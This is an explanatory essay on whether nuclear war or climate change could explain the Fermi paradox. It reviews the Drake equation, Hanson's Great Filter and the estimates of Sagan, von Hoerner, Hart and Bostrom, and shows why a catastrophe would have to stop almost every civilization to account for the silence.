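# Can nuclear war or climate change explain the Fermi paradox?

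## The silence, the Great Filter and the kinds of catastrophe

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between reasons to expect many civilizations in our galaxy and the absence of any sign of them. The galaxy holds on the order of 100 billion stars. Many have planets, and some of those planets are billions of years older than the Earth, so other civilizations could have had a very long head start. Yet astronomers have found no signals, visitors, probes or large engineering works from other civilizations. Writers call this the Great Silence, or the silence. One old explanation is that civilizations destroy themselves, and nuclear war and climate change are the obvious ways they might do so.

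The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised it over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, most likely in the summer of 1950. *Where Is Everybody?* prints letters from Fermi's three companions, whom Jones tracked down in 1984. They disagreed about the year, the number of people at the table and Fermi's exact words. One of them, the physicist Herbert York, recalled Fermi asking, "Don't you ever wonder where everybody is?" York also remembered Fermi multiplying a chain of probabilities, from Earthlike planets to the duration of high technology, and concluding that visitors ought to have come long ago and many times over. York thought Fermi then suggested that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that technological civilization might not last long enough. York called his memory of this last part hazy and told Jones to discount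 it. The idea that civilizations are too short-lived may therefore be as old as the question, but the evidence for that is one uncertain recollection from 34 years later.

The argument now named after Fermi came later than his lunchtime question, and *The Origin of the 'Fermi Paradox'* (2018) finds the argument's history much harder to trace. The best-known early version is Michael Hart's, from 1975. He reasoned that migrants from a single advanced civilization would fill the galaxy within a few million years. Since none have settled the solar system, he concluded that there are no extraterrestrials.

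### Nobody here, and nobody anywhere

Why we see no sign of aliens anywhere is a separate puzzle from Hart's, which is why none are here, and it rests on different evidence. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) warn against reading much into the lack of radio signals, because searches have covered only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. They repeat a comparison from earlier work, in which someone examines a small pool's worth of seawater, finds no dolphins, and concludes that the ocean has none.

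Large engineering works would be harder to miss. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) observed that a civilization that surrounded its star with solar collectors would change the star's light. He added that lifeless physical processes already explain quite well the stars and galaxies astronomers see. He allowed that such engineering might be impossible, or might happen to look natural.

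The absence of visitors is striking mainly because crossing the galaxy need not take long. In *Where Are They?* (2008), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagined a probe that lands on a planet or asteroid, mines raw materials, builds copies of itself and launches them towards other stars. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so crossing it at a tenth of the speed of light would take a million years. Bostrom allowed about two million, to leave time for building at each stop. At a hundredth of the speed of light, he estimated twenty million years, which is still only about 0.2% of the galaxy's age of roughly ten billion years.

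Other models give different numbers but the same conclusion. Prantzos (2013) assumes in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* that ships leave from the newest colonies after a pause to prepare. He finds that a frontier advancing at a hundredth of the speed of light covers the galaxy in about four million years, and one advancing at a thousandth takes forty million. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues add the motion of the stars, which carry their settlements with them. The fastest stars drift at about 100 kilometres per second, and at that speed the frontier crosses the galaxy in at most 300 million years, however slow the ships are.

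None of this amounts to a contradiction in logic. Prantzos reduces the paradox to four premises:

- Ours is not the only technological civilization in the galaxy.
- Ours is typical, and in particular neither the first nor the most advanced.
- Interstellar travel is not too difficult for civilizations somewhat ahead of us, and some have begun to settle the galaxy.
- Settlement takes a small fraction of the galaxy's age.

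If all four hold, aliens should be here, so at least one must be false. Anyone who blames self-destruction for their absence denies that civilizations get as far as settling other stars.

There are other ways out. The model of Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues supplies one, since settlements in it eventually die. The galaxy then reaches a balance in which the occupied share of habitable systems is

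X = 1 − T_l / T_s

where T_l is the average time a settlement needs to launch a ship to a new system and T_s is the average lifetime of a settlement. If settlements last only a quarter longer than the launch interval, four in five of those systems stand empty at any moment. The Earth could be one of them, or could have had settlers so long ago that geology has erased the traces. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) takes a duller line, in which limits to technology leave civilizations with little that we could detect and little reason to explore. These remain live possibilities. The case for blaming a catastrophe only gets going if one supposes that civilizations which avoid catastrophe would, at least sometimes, expand: that is, settle other star systems, in person or by machine, on a scale visible from afar.

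### The Drake equation

Astronomers first treated the matter as one of signals. In November 1961 Frank Drake, who had just carried out a pioneering radio search, wrote a formula on a blackboard at the Green Bank observatory in West Virginia, as the agenda for a small meeting:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of civilizations in the galaxy whose signals we could detect now. The SETI Institute's *SETI 101* defines the factors as follows:

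- R\*: the number of stars suitable for intelligent life that form each year
- f_p: the fraction of those stars that have planets
- n_e: the number of planets per system with an environment suitable for life
- f_l: the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears
- f_i: the fraction of living planets on which intelligence emerges
- f_c: the fraction of civilizations that develop technology with detectable signs
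- L: the average number of years for which such a civilization produces those signs

Drake compared the formula to estimating the number of students at a university by multiplying the number who arrive each year by the years each one stays. The first six factors together correspond to the yearly arrivals, and L to the length of stay. Those at Green Bank guessed that about one new civilization starts transmitting each year. Drake later favoured an L of 10,000 years, which makes N 10,000 as well. Other estimates in the 1960s ranged from fewer than a hundred to two million. National Geographic's *Why alien hunters have spent 60 years finding new solutions* reports that the astronomer Jill Tarter called the equation a way to "organize our ignorance."

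Most discussion of self-destruction, including Carl Sagan's, has been about L, which is easy to misread as the total lifetime of a civilization. Prantzos stresses that it is only the length of the signalling phase. A civilization that gave up radio for something quieter would have a short L but might be thriving. Hanson noticed that the usual formula also treats a civilization that disappears as gone for good, with no allowance for survivors who rebuild.

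A short L would easily explain why radio telescopes have detected no alien signals. If one new habitable planet forms every ten years, which is Prantzos's optimistic figure, and every such planet produces a civilization that broadcasts for a century, ten civilizations would be broadcasting at any time in the whole galaxy. A short L doesn't explain the absence of settlers as easily, because L is an average and a single long-lived civilization could still fill the galaxy.

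### Hanson's nine steps

Hanson therefore replaced the question of who is broadcasting with the question of who gets as far as spreading through space. He listed the stages on the way there, without claiming that the list was complete:

1. The right star system, including organic chemicals
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single-cell life, such as bacteria
4. More complex single cells, such as those with a nucleus
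5. Reproduction by sex
6. Organisms made of many cells
7. Large-brained animals that use tools
8. Humanity's present stage
9. A "colonization explosion"

The last of these steps is an outward rush of settlement, eventually at close to the speed of light, that has spread too widely for any single disaster to stop. Nothing we can see appears to have reached that stage, so at least one step must be much less likely than it looks. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes completing all the steps so improbable. The early filter is the part before humanity's present stage, and the late filter is the part after it, between steps 8 and 9.

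A simple product shows how the two parts trade off. Let n be the number of suitable star systems, e the chance that one of them produces a civilization like ours, and p the pass rate, meaning the share of civilizations at our stage that go on to expand visibly. The expected number of visible expansions is then

n × e × p

The silence is evidence that this number is small, but we can't tell from it whether e or p is responsible. If life and intelligence arise easily, e is large and p has to be tiny. This is why Hanson concluded that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, and why Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile. Life that had arisen independently on a neighbouring planet would suggest that the first steps are easy, which would make it more likely that the hard ones are still ahead of us.

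Bostrom argues that the early steps may be hard even though they happened on Earth, because every observer, in any universe, lives on a planet where they happened. Hanson uses an analogy with locks to explain why the time evolution took to complete a hard step on Earth doesn't show how improbable the step was either. Suppose someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The attempt almost always fails. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the last two take about 0.24 hours each on average, although one is ten times as hard as the other.

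Hanson thought most of the filter was early, at some biological step, but he listed nuclear war and ecological collapse among the dangers that might make up a late filter. The idea persists in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), which gives technological self-destruction as its example of a filter in our future.

### How bad is bad enough?

Some forms of "self-destruction" leave much more behind than others. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) classified dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He called a danger "endurable" if they can and "terminal" if they cannot. A world war with conventional weapons would be global and endurable, and so, in his view, would moderate global warming. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable.

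A global catastrophe does vast harm worldwide but leaves survivors who may recover. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom directed, set only a loose threshold for the harm. Ten thousand deaths, as in a major earthquake, are too few, and ten million, as in an influenza pandemic, are enough. Some global catastrophes would cause a collapse, the loss of industrial society over most of the world. Recovery means that the survivors or their descendants rebuild it. Past collapses, such as the fall of Rome or of the Maya cities, were only regional.

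An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the end of *Homo sapiens* would not necessarily be a catastrophe, because our descendants might have evolved into a new species and flourished. The extinction that matters is the premature end of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. Greaves also describes existential catastrophes that leave people alive, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

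From least to most severe, with one example of each:

| Kind of catastrophe | What ends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe without collapse | Many lives, while industrial society carries on | An influenza pandemic that kills ten million people |
| Collapse with recovery | Industrial society, for a time | A nuclear war after which the survivors' descendants rebuild industry |
| Existential catastrophe without extinction | Most of humanity's potential, for good | A nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild |
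| Extinction | Humanity and any successors | The impact of an asteroid large enough to kill everyone |

Nuclear war appears twice in the table, and the two entries differ only in what the survivors manage to do afterwards. Climate change is just as hard to classify. Moderate warming is endurable on Bostrom's scale, while Greaves counts climate change as existential if it is extreme enough to greatly and permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

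A catastrophe can explain the silence only if it permanently prevents expansion, and even one that is severe by this scale might not. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe for those who lived under it, but the dictators might well settle the galaxy, and we would see what they built.

The question is whether nuclear war or climate change could stop nearly every civilization at our stage from ever expanding, and so keep the pass rate close to zero. Either could kill many millions of people even if it couldn't do that, and a government doesn't need an opinion about civilizations around other stars to decide how much to spend on preventing those deaths.

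## What Carl Sagan and others claimed about self-destruction

Carl Sagan, the American astronomer who presented the television series *Cosmos*, did a great deal to connect nuclear war with the search for other civilizations. It is easy to come away from his work with a single thesis: civilizations discover nuclear weapons, blow themselves up and leave the galaxy quiet. That thesis runs together three claims:

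- A nuclear war could cause human extinction.
- Extinction would be far worse than a war with survivors.
- Civilizations destroy themselves so often that this explains the silence.

Sagan argued that human extinction was possible and would be uniquely bad. He also took seriously the idea that self-destruction might explain why we haven't detected other civilizations, but his own estimate of about a million civilizations in the galaxy counted against it. These claims are independent, since nuclear war might be able to kill every human being even if most civilizations elsewhere never fight one, and human extinction could be a terrible loss whether the rest of the galaxy is crowded or empty.

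### Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

Long before Sagan wrote about the danger, some of the physicists who built the first nuclear weapons thought such weapons threatened humanity. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983), an article in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, opened with some of their warnings. In one, from October 1949, less than a year before the lunch at Los Alamos, Fermi and the physicist I. I. Rabi wrote that the proposed hydrogen bomb's unlimited destructiveness made its very existence "a danger to humanity". Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in 1983 that an all-out war would set humanity back centuries and might, "with a certain degree of probability", destroy it as a species.

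Those warnings didn't explain how the last survivors would die. By 1983 Sagan and four colleagues had a mechanism, nuclear winter, in which smoke and dust from the explosions darken and chill the Earth. Forty biologists met that April to work out how the cold, darkness, radioactive fallout and a damaged ozone layer would affect living things. *Long-Term Biological Consequences of Nuclear War* (Ehrlich, Harwell and colleagues, 1983), which Sagan co-wrote, reported their findings in *Science* that December.

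In the scenario they described, farming fails across the Northern Hemisphere and survivors of the explosions begin to starve. They turn to wild plants and animals, which the cold and darkness are also killing. Eventually, there might be nobody left in the Northern Hemisphere. Human extinction would also require the damage to reach the Southern Hemisphere, which the biologists thought possible. The human population might then fall to prehistoric levels or below, and extinction "cannot be excluded". Ehrlich and colleagues presented this as the consensus of the meeting.

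The biologists wrote that human extinction "cannot be excluded", but they attached no probability to it. Sagan wrote that nobody could know the worst would happen, but that it was wise to consider the worst when its probability "is not extremely small". He was less cautious about publicity, and took the warning to the popular press in October 1983, about two months before the scientific papers came out, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. A modest chance of extinction is a good reason to alarm the public, but it is a much weaker basis for explaining the Fermi paradox, because war would have to end nearly all civilizations.

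### What extinction would cost

Sagan's second concern was how to compare a war that kills everyone with one that kills several hundred million people. Some of his contemporaries held that the first would be only about ten times worse, since it would kill about ten times as many people. Sagan replied that this leaves out everyone who would have lived afterwards.

He assumed that the population stays constant, that people live for about 100 years, and that humanity would otherwise last ten million years, which he took as typical of a successful species. Ten million years is 100,000 lifetimes of 100 years. With about five billion people alive at a time, the figure that his total implies, the sum is

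100,000 × 5 billion = 500 trillion people

By this measure, extinction is a million times worse than the smaller war, which would kill 500 million people. Sagan didn't think numbers captured the whole loss, and he mentioned culture, science and the significance of our ancestors' lives as other measures.

Whether people who are never born should count in this way is an ethical question, but the comparison also rests on an assumption that matters for the Fermi paradox. The factor of a million is right only if the survivors of the smaller war and their descendants last for the rest of the ten million years. If the war left a few people who never rebuilt, most of those 500 trillion lives might be lost as well. Sagan's calculation therefore assumes that civilization recovers from a war with survivors, which would leave it millions of years to build radio telescopes or starships.

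### Von Hoerner's four endings

The idea that civilizations usually destroy themselves entered the scientific literature on extraterrestrials well before the idea of nuclear winter. In 1961 the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner published *The Search for Signals from Other Civilizations* in *Science*. He wanted to know how far away the nearest transmitter was likely to be, and for that he needed a value for L, the average lifetime of a communicating civilization. He wasn't trying to explain a silence, because astronomers had hardly begun to listen. Project Ozma, Drake's search of the year before, had targeted just two nearby stars, as the cryptologist Lambros Callimahos recounted in 1965 in *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*.

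He assumed that every technological civilization comes to one of four ends, and he guessed a probability and a typical lifetime for each. Multiplying the two gives the number of years that each ending adds to the average:

| Ending | Probability | Typical lifetime in years | Years added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction of all life on the planet | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Destruction of higher life only | 60% | 30 | 18 |
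| Physical or spiritual degeneration | 15% | 30,000 | 4,500 |
| Loss of interest in science and technology | 20% | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The average is about 6,500 years. He also considered a fifth possibility, that a civilization might last without limit, and gave it a probability of zero.

Von Hoerner guessed that nearly two thirds of civilizations perish violently, most of them within a few decades. But these violent endings have little to do with his average lifetime. As the last column shows, they contribute only 23 of its 6,500 years. If no civilization destroyed itself, and all of them degenerated or lost interest in the same proportions as before, the average would rise to about 18,600 years, less than three times as long. His average is low because he assumed that no civilization lasts for millions of years.

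Von Hoerner also allowed that another intelligent species could eventually evolve on most of his ruined planets, because only the higher forms of life had died out there. The aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin made the same point in *Mistakes in the Drake Equation* (2018), an article for the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams. He argued that a planet that already has complex plants and animals could produce a new technological species in about 20 million years, compared with the four billion years a new planet would need. He estimated that the galaxy has two billion planets with complex life, which would produce about 100 new civilizations every year.

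The figure of 20 million years is very uncertain. Hanson notes that many biologists consider human-like tool use an evolutionary accident because it has arisen only once on Earth. If they are right, a planet that loses its only technological species may never produce another. But if Zubrin is closer to the truth, self-destruction would have to happen repeatedly on the same planets to explain the Fermi paradox.

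Despite his grim assumptions, von Hoerner didn't think we were alone. In a 1979 interview with the magazine Cosmic Search, he said that with only one example, the best guess is that we are average, although we can't tell how wrong that guess might be. He therefore expected "a very large number" of similar planets and civilizations.

### How a few survivors change the average

Sagan thought von Hoerner was much too pessimistic, and they disagreed mainly about that probability of zero. In *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, Sagan (1963) estimated that one new technical civilization appears in the galaxy every ten years. He then considered two extremes for L. A civilization might destroy itself within a century of learning to communicate across space, or it might learn to live with itself in that time, in which case it would probably never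 destroy itself and could last for more than 100 million years. The galaxy would contain fewer than ten civilizations at any moment if all of them destroyed themselves within a century, and more than ten million if all of them learned to live with themselves.

Sagan admitted there was a "sober possibility" that our own civilization would last only decades. But he thought it reasonable that at least a few per cent of civilizations would avoid destruction, stay interested in communication and survive natural disasters. He therefore adopted an average lifetime of ten million years, which gave an estimate of about one million existing civilizations.

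It may seem strange that a few per cent of civilizations can have so much influence. Let s be the share that survives, T_short the lifetime of those that don't, and T_long the lifetime of those that do. The average is

L = (1 − s) × T_short + s × T_long

If a fraction s = 1% of civilizations survive for T_long = 100 million years and the rest destroy themselves after T_short = 100 years, the survivors contribute one million years to the average lifetime and the others contribute 99 years. At Sagan's rate of one new civilization every ten years, about 100,000 would exist at any time, and only about ten of those would later destroy themselves. The expected number of long-lived survivors would fall below one only if fewer than one civilization in ten million survived.

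The same calculation shows how much von Hoerner's average depended on his zero for long-lived civilizations. If he had moved just one percentage point of his probabilities to a lifetime of 100 million years, the average would have jumped from 6,500 years to about a million. Neither astronomer had evidence to justify his choice. Sagan conceded that for L there was "not even one known terrestrial example". Sagan's assumption that danger almost disappears after the first century is also open to doubt, since a long-lived civilization may keep discovering new ways to destroy itself. The calculation shows only that, if even a small share of civilizations become very long-lived, the number of others that destroy themselves has little effect on the average lifetime.

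Sagan's co-author, the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii, worried more about self-destruction than Sagan did. Their book, *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), was an enlarged version of one Shklovskii had published in Russian in 1962. Callimahos reports that in 1965 Shklovskii listed five crises that a developing civilization faces, any of which might be fatal. The first was thermonuclear war or some other uncontrollable discovery. The others were genetic danger, an overproduction of information, excessive specialization forced by the limits of the individual brain, and the creation of artificial intelligent beings. The book still encouraged readers to expect other civilizations, even though self-destruction was one of the things it had to estimate. A former colleague of Sagan's at Cornell, writing on the website Edge, recalled its conclusion as between 10,000 and two million advanced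 civilizations in the galaxy.

### The estimate in *Cosmos*

Sagan brought the argument to a much larger audience in the twelfth episode of *Cosmos*, broadcast on 14 December 1980, and in the book that went with the series. He used a slightly different form of the Drake equation. It begins with all the stars in the galaxy, and in place of L it has the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which a technical civilization exists there. His guesses were:

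- 400 billion stars in the galaxy
- planets around a third of them
- two planets suitable for life in each of those systems
- life on a third of the suitable planets, which makes roughly 100 billion living worlds
- a technical civilization, at some time, on 1% of the living worlds, which makes about a billion

The number of civilizations in the galaxy then depends on how long they last. If each one survives for a few decades on a planet that is billions of years old, it exists for about one 100-millionth of the planet's lifetime. With a billion such planets, that leaves ten civilizations in the whole galaxy. If 1% of them instead get through what Sagan called technological adolescence and then last about as long as their planets do, the average fraction rises to one in 100, and the galaxy has ten million civilizations. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Many Aliens Are in the Milky Way?*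 describes the range he presented to viewers as "a pitiful few" to millions.

Sagan clearly preferred the larger number. Near the end of the series, according to George Basalla's *Civilized Life in the Universe*, he told viewers that millions of civilizations were filling space with radio messages, an "Encyclopedia Galactica" of knowledge built up over millions of years.

Sagan's calculation is therefore an argument against explaining the silence by self-destruction. In his hopeful case, 99 out of every 100 civilizations destroy themselves, and ten million still remain. Getting a quiet galaxy from his calculation requires smaller numbers at the start or a far smaller share of survivors at the end.

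More pessimistic writers have assumed that civilizations soon destroy themselves. *Xenology*, a textbook on extraterrestrial life, argues that this is plausible because the world's weapons amounted to more than ten tons of TNT for every person alive, and a few dozen people could decide to use them. If L, the average lifetime of a civilization, is only 100 years, the book's version of the Drake equation leaves one civilization in the galaxy, our own. But a few long-lived civilizations would raise that average considerably. If one in a thousand lasted for 100 million years, the average would be about 100,000 years, and the same equation would give a thousand civilizations.

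The explanation still has supporters. Starlust's *Scientists think advanced civilizations like ours may not last long*, a 2026 news report, describes a study by two researchers who put the lifespan of technological civilizations at no more than about 5,000 years. Self-destruction, including nuclear war and man-made pandemics, heads their list of causes. They calculated how short lifetimes must be if short lifetimes explain our lack of contact with aliens, so the figure isn't independent evidence that civilizations die young.

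### From radio signals to settlement

Sagan's estimate of a million civilizations in the galaxy didn't conflict with anything radio astronomers had observed, because the nearest would still be several hundred light years away and a short search could easily miss it. He was mainly counting "societies capable of radio astronomy", as he wrote in Cosmic Search, and he hoped to hear from one of them. He wrote that a single message would show that it is possible to live through technological adolescence. Von Hoerner expected the first messages to include advice on how to avoid self-destruction.

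Sagan also considered interstellar travel in his 1963 paper. He calculated that a ship could reach the centre of the galaxy in 21 years of crew time if it accelerated at the strength of Earth's gravity for half the journey and slowed down at the same rate for the other half. Time passes more slowly aboard a ship moving close to the speed of light, so tens of thousands of years would pass at home before the crew returned. He saw no fundamental energy problem in building such ships. If each of a million civilizations launched one a year, an average star would receive a visit every 100,000 years, and a planet with intelligent life about every 10,000 years. Sagan concluded that aliens had probably visited the Earth at least once in historical times, and suggested studying certain ancient legends and the possibility of abandoned bases in the solar system.

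Sagan's travellers, however, took samples and left. Hart and Hanson asked about settlers, who would stay, multiply and send out ships of their own. Sagan's assumptions make the absence of such settlers hard to explain. He assumed a million civilizations, some of them 100 million years old, with technology that could take them anywhere in the galaxy. Even slow settlers would need far less than 100 million years to cover it.

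A chapter published by the National Space Society, an American group that promotes life in space, considers whether civilizations "perish by their own hand" before they gain a foothold in the galaxy. The chapter allows for up to 880,000 places where civilizations might have arisen, so self-destruction would have to account for a great many cases. Sagan had already argued that civilizations exist and that some of them avoid self-destruction, so he had to explain why the long-lived ones had not settled here.

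### Survivors who stay at home

In the early 1980s, Sagan and the physicist William Newman looked for that reason. They were answering another physicist, Frank Tipler, who had argued that a single advanced civilization would have filled the galaxy with self-copying probes by now. Sagan and Newman first modelled settlement as a slow diffusion driven by population growth, so it would hardly spread if the population hardly grew. In 1983 they added an argument about the character of the settlers.

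In the central passage, which Hanson quotes, Sagan and Newman wrote that a species with nuclear weapons has two possible futures. It can destroy itself, or it can shed the territoriality and aggression it has inherited, so that its rival groups coexist in "mutual respect". They argued that this change has to reach every individual in the civilization "with very high precision", and that a society that has gone through it would be the least likely to take up "aggressive galactic imperialism".

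In this argument, nuclear weapons eliminate only the warlike civilizations, which destroy themselves before they can reach the stars. Peaceful civilizations survive but have no wish to take over the galaxy. Sagan could then keep his million long-lived civilizations and still account for the absence of settlers. Other writers of the time reached similar conclusions. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis expected the galaxy's survivors to be stable, ethical and spiritual civilizations that had given up material growth.

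Hanson objected that such a theory has to work "with a very high reliability". If half of all surviving civilizations became peaceful and stayed home, the other half would still spread, and the theory would explain only a small part of the Great Filter. He granted that near-perfect reliability is logically possible, but complained that these writers "offer no reasons" to expect it. He called their theories closer to wishful thinking than to serious social science.

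Hanson also doubted that peaceful groups are more likely to stay at home. Groups tend to fight and colonize more while they are powerful, because they can. After allowing for that, he knew of no correlation between fighting and colonizing, and no theoretical reason to expect one. Crabgrass, for example, spreads across a lawn without hostility towards its neighbours. Even if a nuclear crisis did remove the urge to expand, natural selection could restore it, because as long as people still differed, the few who wanted to settle new places would leave more descendants than those who didn't. Hanson thought that only a strong world government that controlled births, economic growth and even the spread of ideas could prevent this.

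Not all of Sagan's contemporaries shared his picture of restraint. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev assumed in 1985 that civilizations have "no inner, inherent limitations" on the scale of their activities, as quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017).

The best reply to Hanson is to accept his world government and argue that survival requires one. In 1963 Sagan suggested that a very long-lived society would "exercise self-selection on its members", so that genetic change could never undermine its technical civilization. If small groups can make weapons of mass destruction, a society may have to watch every such group permanently to last a million years. The same controls would probably cover starships, because a fast ship is a weapon. A 1,000-tonne ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light has as much kinetic energy as about 100,000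 megatons of TNT, roughly seven times the combined American and Soviet arsenals that Sagan described in 1983. Sagan and Newman argued that any prudent civilization would forbid Tipler's probes, because machines that copy themselves without limit are so dangerous. Von Hoerner later considered the possibility that all surviving civilizations had been forced to become highly regimented.

This explanation at least supplies the kind of reason that Hanson found missing. It connects the control that prevents self-destruction with control over who may leave, so the survivors don't all have to become gentle by coincidence. But the controls must hold in nearly every surviving civilization for millions of years, and a single group that escapes to another star is beyond their reach. The government must also never want to expand. A regime that could stop its subjects from leaving could also send out settlers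 under its own command, and might want to, if only so that no disaster on one planet could end its rule.

Even if the reply succeeds, the galaxy is quiet because of political decisions, not nuclear war itself. War, or the fear of it, pushes civilizations into a certain kind of politics. The survivors are technically advanced and able to travel, but we don't see them because someone on every one of their worlds decided that nobody should go.

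## Why an explanation must apply to almost every civilization

Sagan and Newman's peaceful survivors explain the Fermi paradox only if all of them stay at home. Explanations that rely on disaster have the same weakness, because nuclear war or climate change might end most civilizations, but the rest could still expand.

The argument has four steps:

1. Many other civilizations in the galaxy have reached our stage.
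2. If any of them had gone on to expand, we would see the results.
3. We see nothing of the kind.
4. Almost none of them expanded, so the pass rate is tiny.

If this is right, a danger must stop almost every civilization that reaches our stage to explain the silence. The first two steps are disputable, and the conclusion also depends on each civilization's fate being independent of the others'.

### How small the pass rate must be

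Let m be the number of other civilizations in the galaxy that have ever reached our stage (n × e in the earlier product), and let p again be the pass rate. Each civilization fails to expand with probability 1 − p. If their fates are independent, the chance of silence is the chance that all m of them fail:

(1 − p)^m ≈ exp(−m × p)

Here exp is the exponential function, and the approximation is close whenever p is small.

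Sagan's guesses in *Cosmos* put m at about a billion, and his earlier rate gives the same total over the galaxy's ten billion years. The chance of silence falls to 5% when m × p is about 3, so with a billion civilizations, the pass rate p can't be much above three in a billion.

If some danger destroyed 90% of a billion civilizations, 100 million would remain. A danger that destroyed 99% would leave ten million, and one that destroyed 99.9999% would leave a thousand.

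The survivors might fail to expand for other reasons, but they would have to fail very consistently. Hanson gives humanity a better than one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a colonization explosion within the next million years. If each of the 100 million survivors had a one-in-a-thousand chance, about 100,000 of them would expand.

The requirement is much looser when civilizations are few:

| Other civilizations that reach our stage | Highest pass rate that leaves a 5% chance of silence | Chance of silence if 90% fail and the rest expand |
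|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 100 | 3% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | less than 1 in 10^457 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | effectively zero |

The formula gives every civilization the same chance of expanding, which is surely wrong, but allowing for differences doesn't help explain the paradox. If 99% of civilizations were certain to destroy themselves and the other 1% had an even chance of expanding, 0.5% would expand on average, or five million out of a billion. The result depends mostly on the least vulnerable species, and we know nothing about them.

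### From Hart to Alexander

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) had already applied this reasoning to nuclear war. He listed self-destruction among the "sociological" explanations, along with the ideas that aliens prefer spiritual contemplation to space travel and that they keep the Earth as a wildlife preserve. He rejected all of them because each would have to hold for every civilization at all times. Contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of a planet orbiting Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but a thousand years later their descendants could have had other interests. Even if their interests never changed, nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair either, and that would still need explaining. Hart allowed that one or two civilizations might have destroyed themselves in nuclear wars, but he found it implausible that "every one of 10,000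 alien civilizations has done so".

Hart required a sociological explanation to hold for every civilization at all times. The second requirement is a serious problem for explanations based on contemplation, because a contemplative civilization can change its mind. It is less of a problem for self-destruction, which has to happen only once per planet, provided that nobody survives to rebuild. But it still has to happen on nearly every planet where a civilization arises.

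Hart also complained that no accepted theory predicts that most advanced civilizations will blow themselves up. The only known example is the human species, which hasn't done so. One example cannot establish a failure rate of 99.97%, roughly the rate his 10,000 civilizations would require.

*The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) reviewed the debate over the Fermi paradox. According to a lecturer's summary of the paper, an explanation must apply to almost every civilization because, even if only one in a hundred survived, the survivors would settle into a long maturity and should come to dominate the galaxy.

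Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one in a million worlds at our stage avoids a massive nuclear war or ecological disaster. Even then, he noted, most of the Great Filter would still need another explanation. He was considering the whole observable universe, which has about 10^22 stars. To leave about one success among them, the filter must reduce the number by 22 factors of ten, and a one-in-a-million survival rate would account for only six.

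Hanson suggested how nine hard biological steps and two others, getting the right planet and not destroying ourselves, might together explain the Fermi paradox. In *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) multiply eleven steps, each with a chance of one in a hundred, to get 10^−22. A danger that one civilization in a million survives would supply six of those 22 factors of ten, while a danger that one in ten survives would supply only one. Even within our own galaxy, if a billion civilizations each had a one in a million chance of expanding, about a thousand would expand.

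Bostrom turned the argument into a test for any proposed Great Filter. It must be plausible that the danger destroys virtually all sufficiently advanced civilizations. A significant chance of destroying humanity is not enough. He used the test to rule out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes because they happen at random. Even if they destroyed many civilizations, others would escape by luck and could go on to settle the universe.

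Asteroid impact rates support his argument. According to Wilman and colleagues, an object about ten kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, hits the Earth roughly every 100 million years. If a civilization needs a million years to spread beyond its own planetary system, it has about a 1% chance of being hit by one first. Other systems may be more dangerous. In *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) points to the nearby star Tau Ceti, whose debris disc may have about twelve times the mass of our Kuiper belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune. But asteroids could explain the silence only if almost every inhabited system were far more dangerous than ours.

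Bostrom thought the most likely late filter was a technology that virtually every advanced civilization discovers and that almost always leads to disaster. Nuclear weapons could well meet the first condition. The second is much harder to meet, and the explanation fails without it, however strong the evidence for the first.

In *Don't fear the Filter*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) applied the argument to global warming and nuclear war. He reasoned that to be the Great Filter, global warming would have to kill 999,999,999 out of every billion civilizations. He could imagine it killing 100 million of them, or even 900 million. But occasionally one would reach space before it ruined its planet, and we would have met the aliens who "passed their Kyoto Protocols", a reference to the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gas emissions. His figure is about right for a galaxy with a billion civilizations.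 If each has a one-in-a-billion chance of getting through, the chance that none does is about 37%. If each has a one-in-ten chance, as it would if warming killed 900 million, there is no realistic chance that none gets through.

### If there are few civilizations

The case against a 90% danger is weakest when m is small. With only ten other civilizations, there is a 35% chance that all ten would fail, so silence would not be very surprising. But the early filter would then explain most of the silence. If a galaxy of 100 billion stars produces only ten civilizations, the early filter has cut the number of candidates by a factor of ten billion, and the danger cuts it by a further factor of ten.

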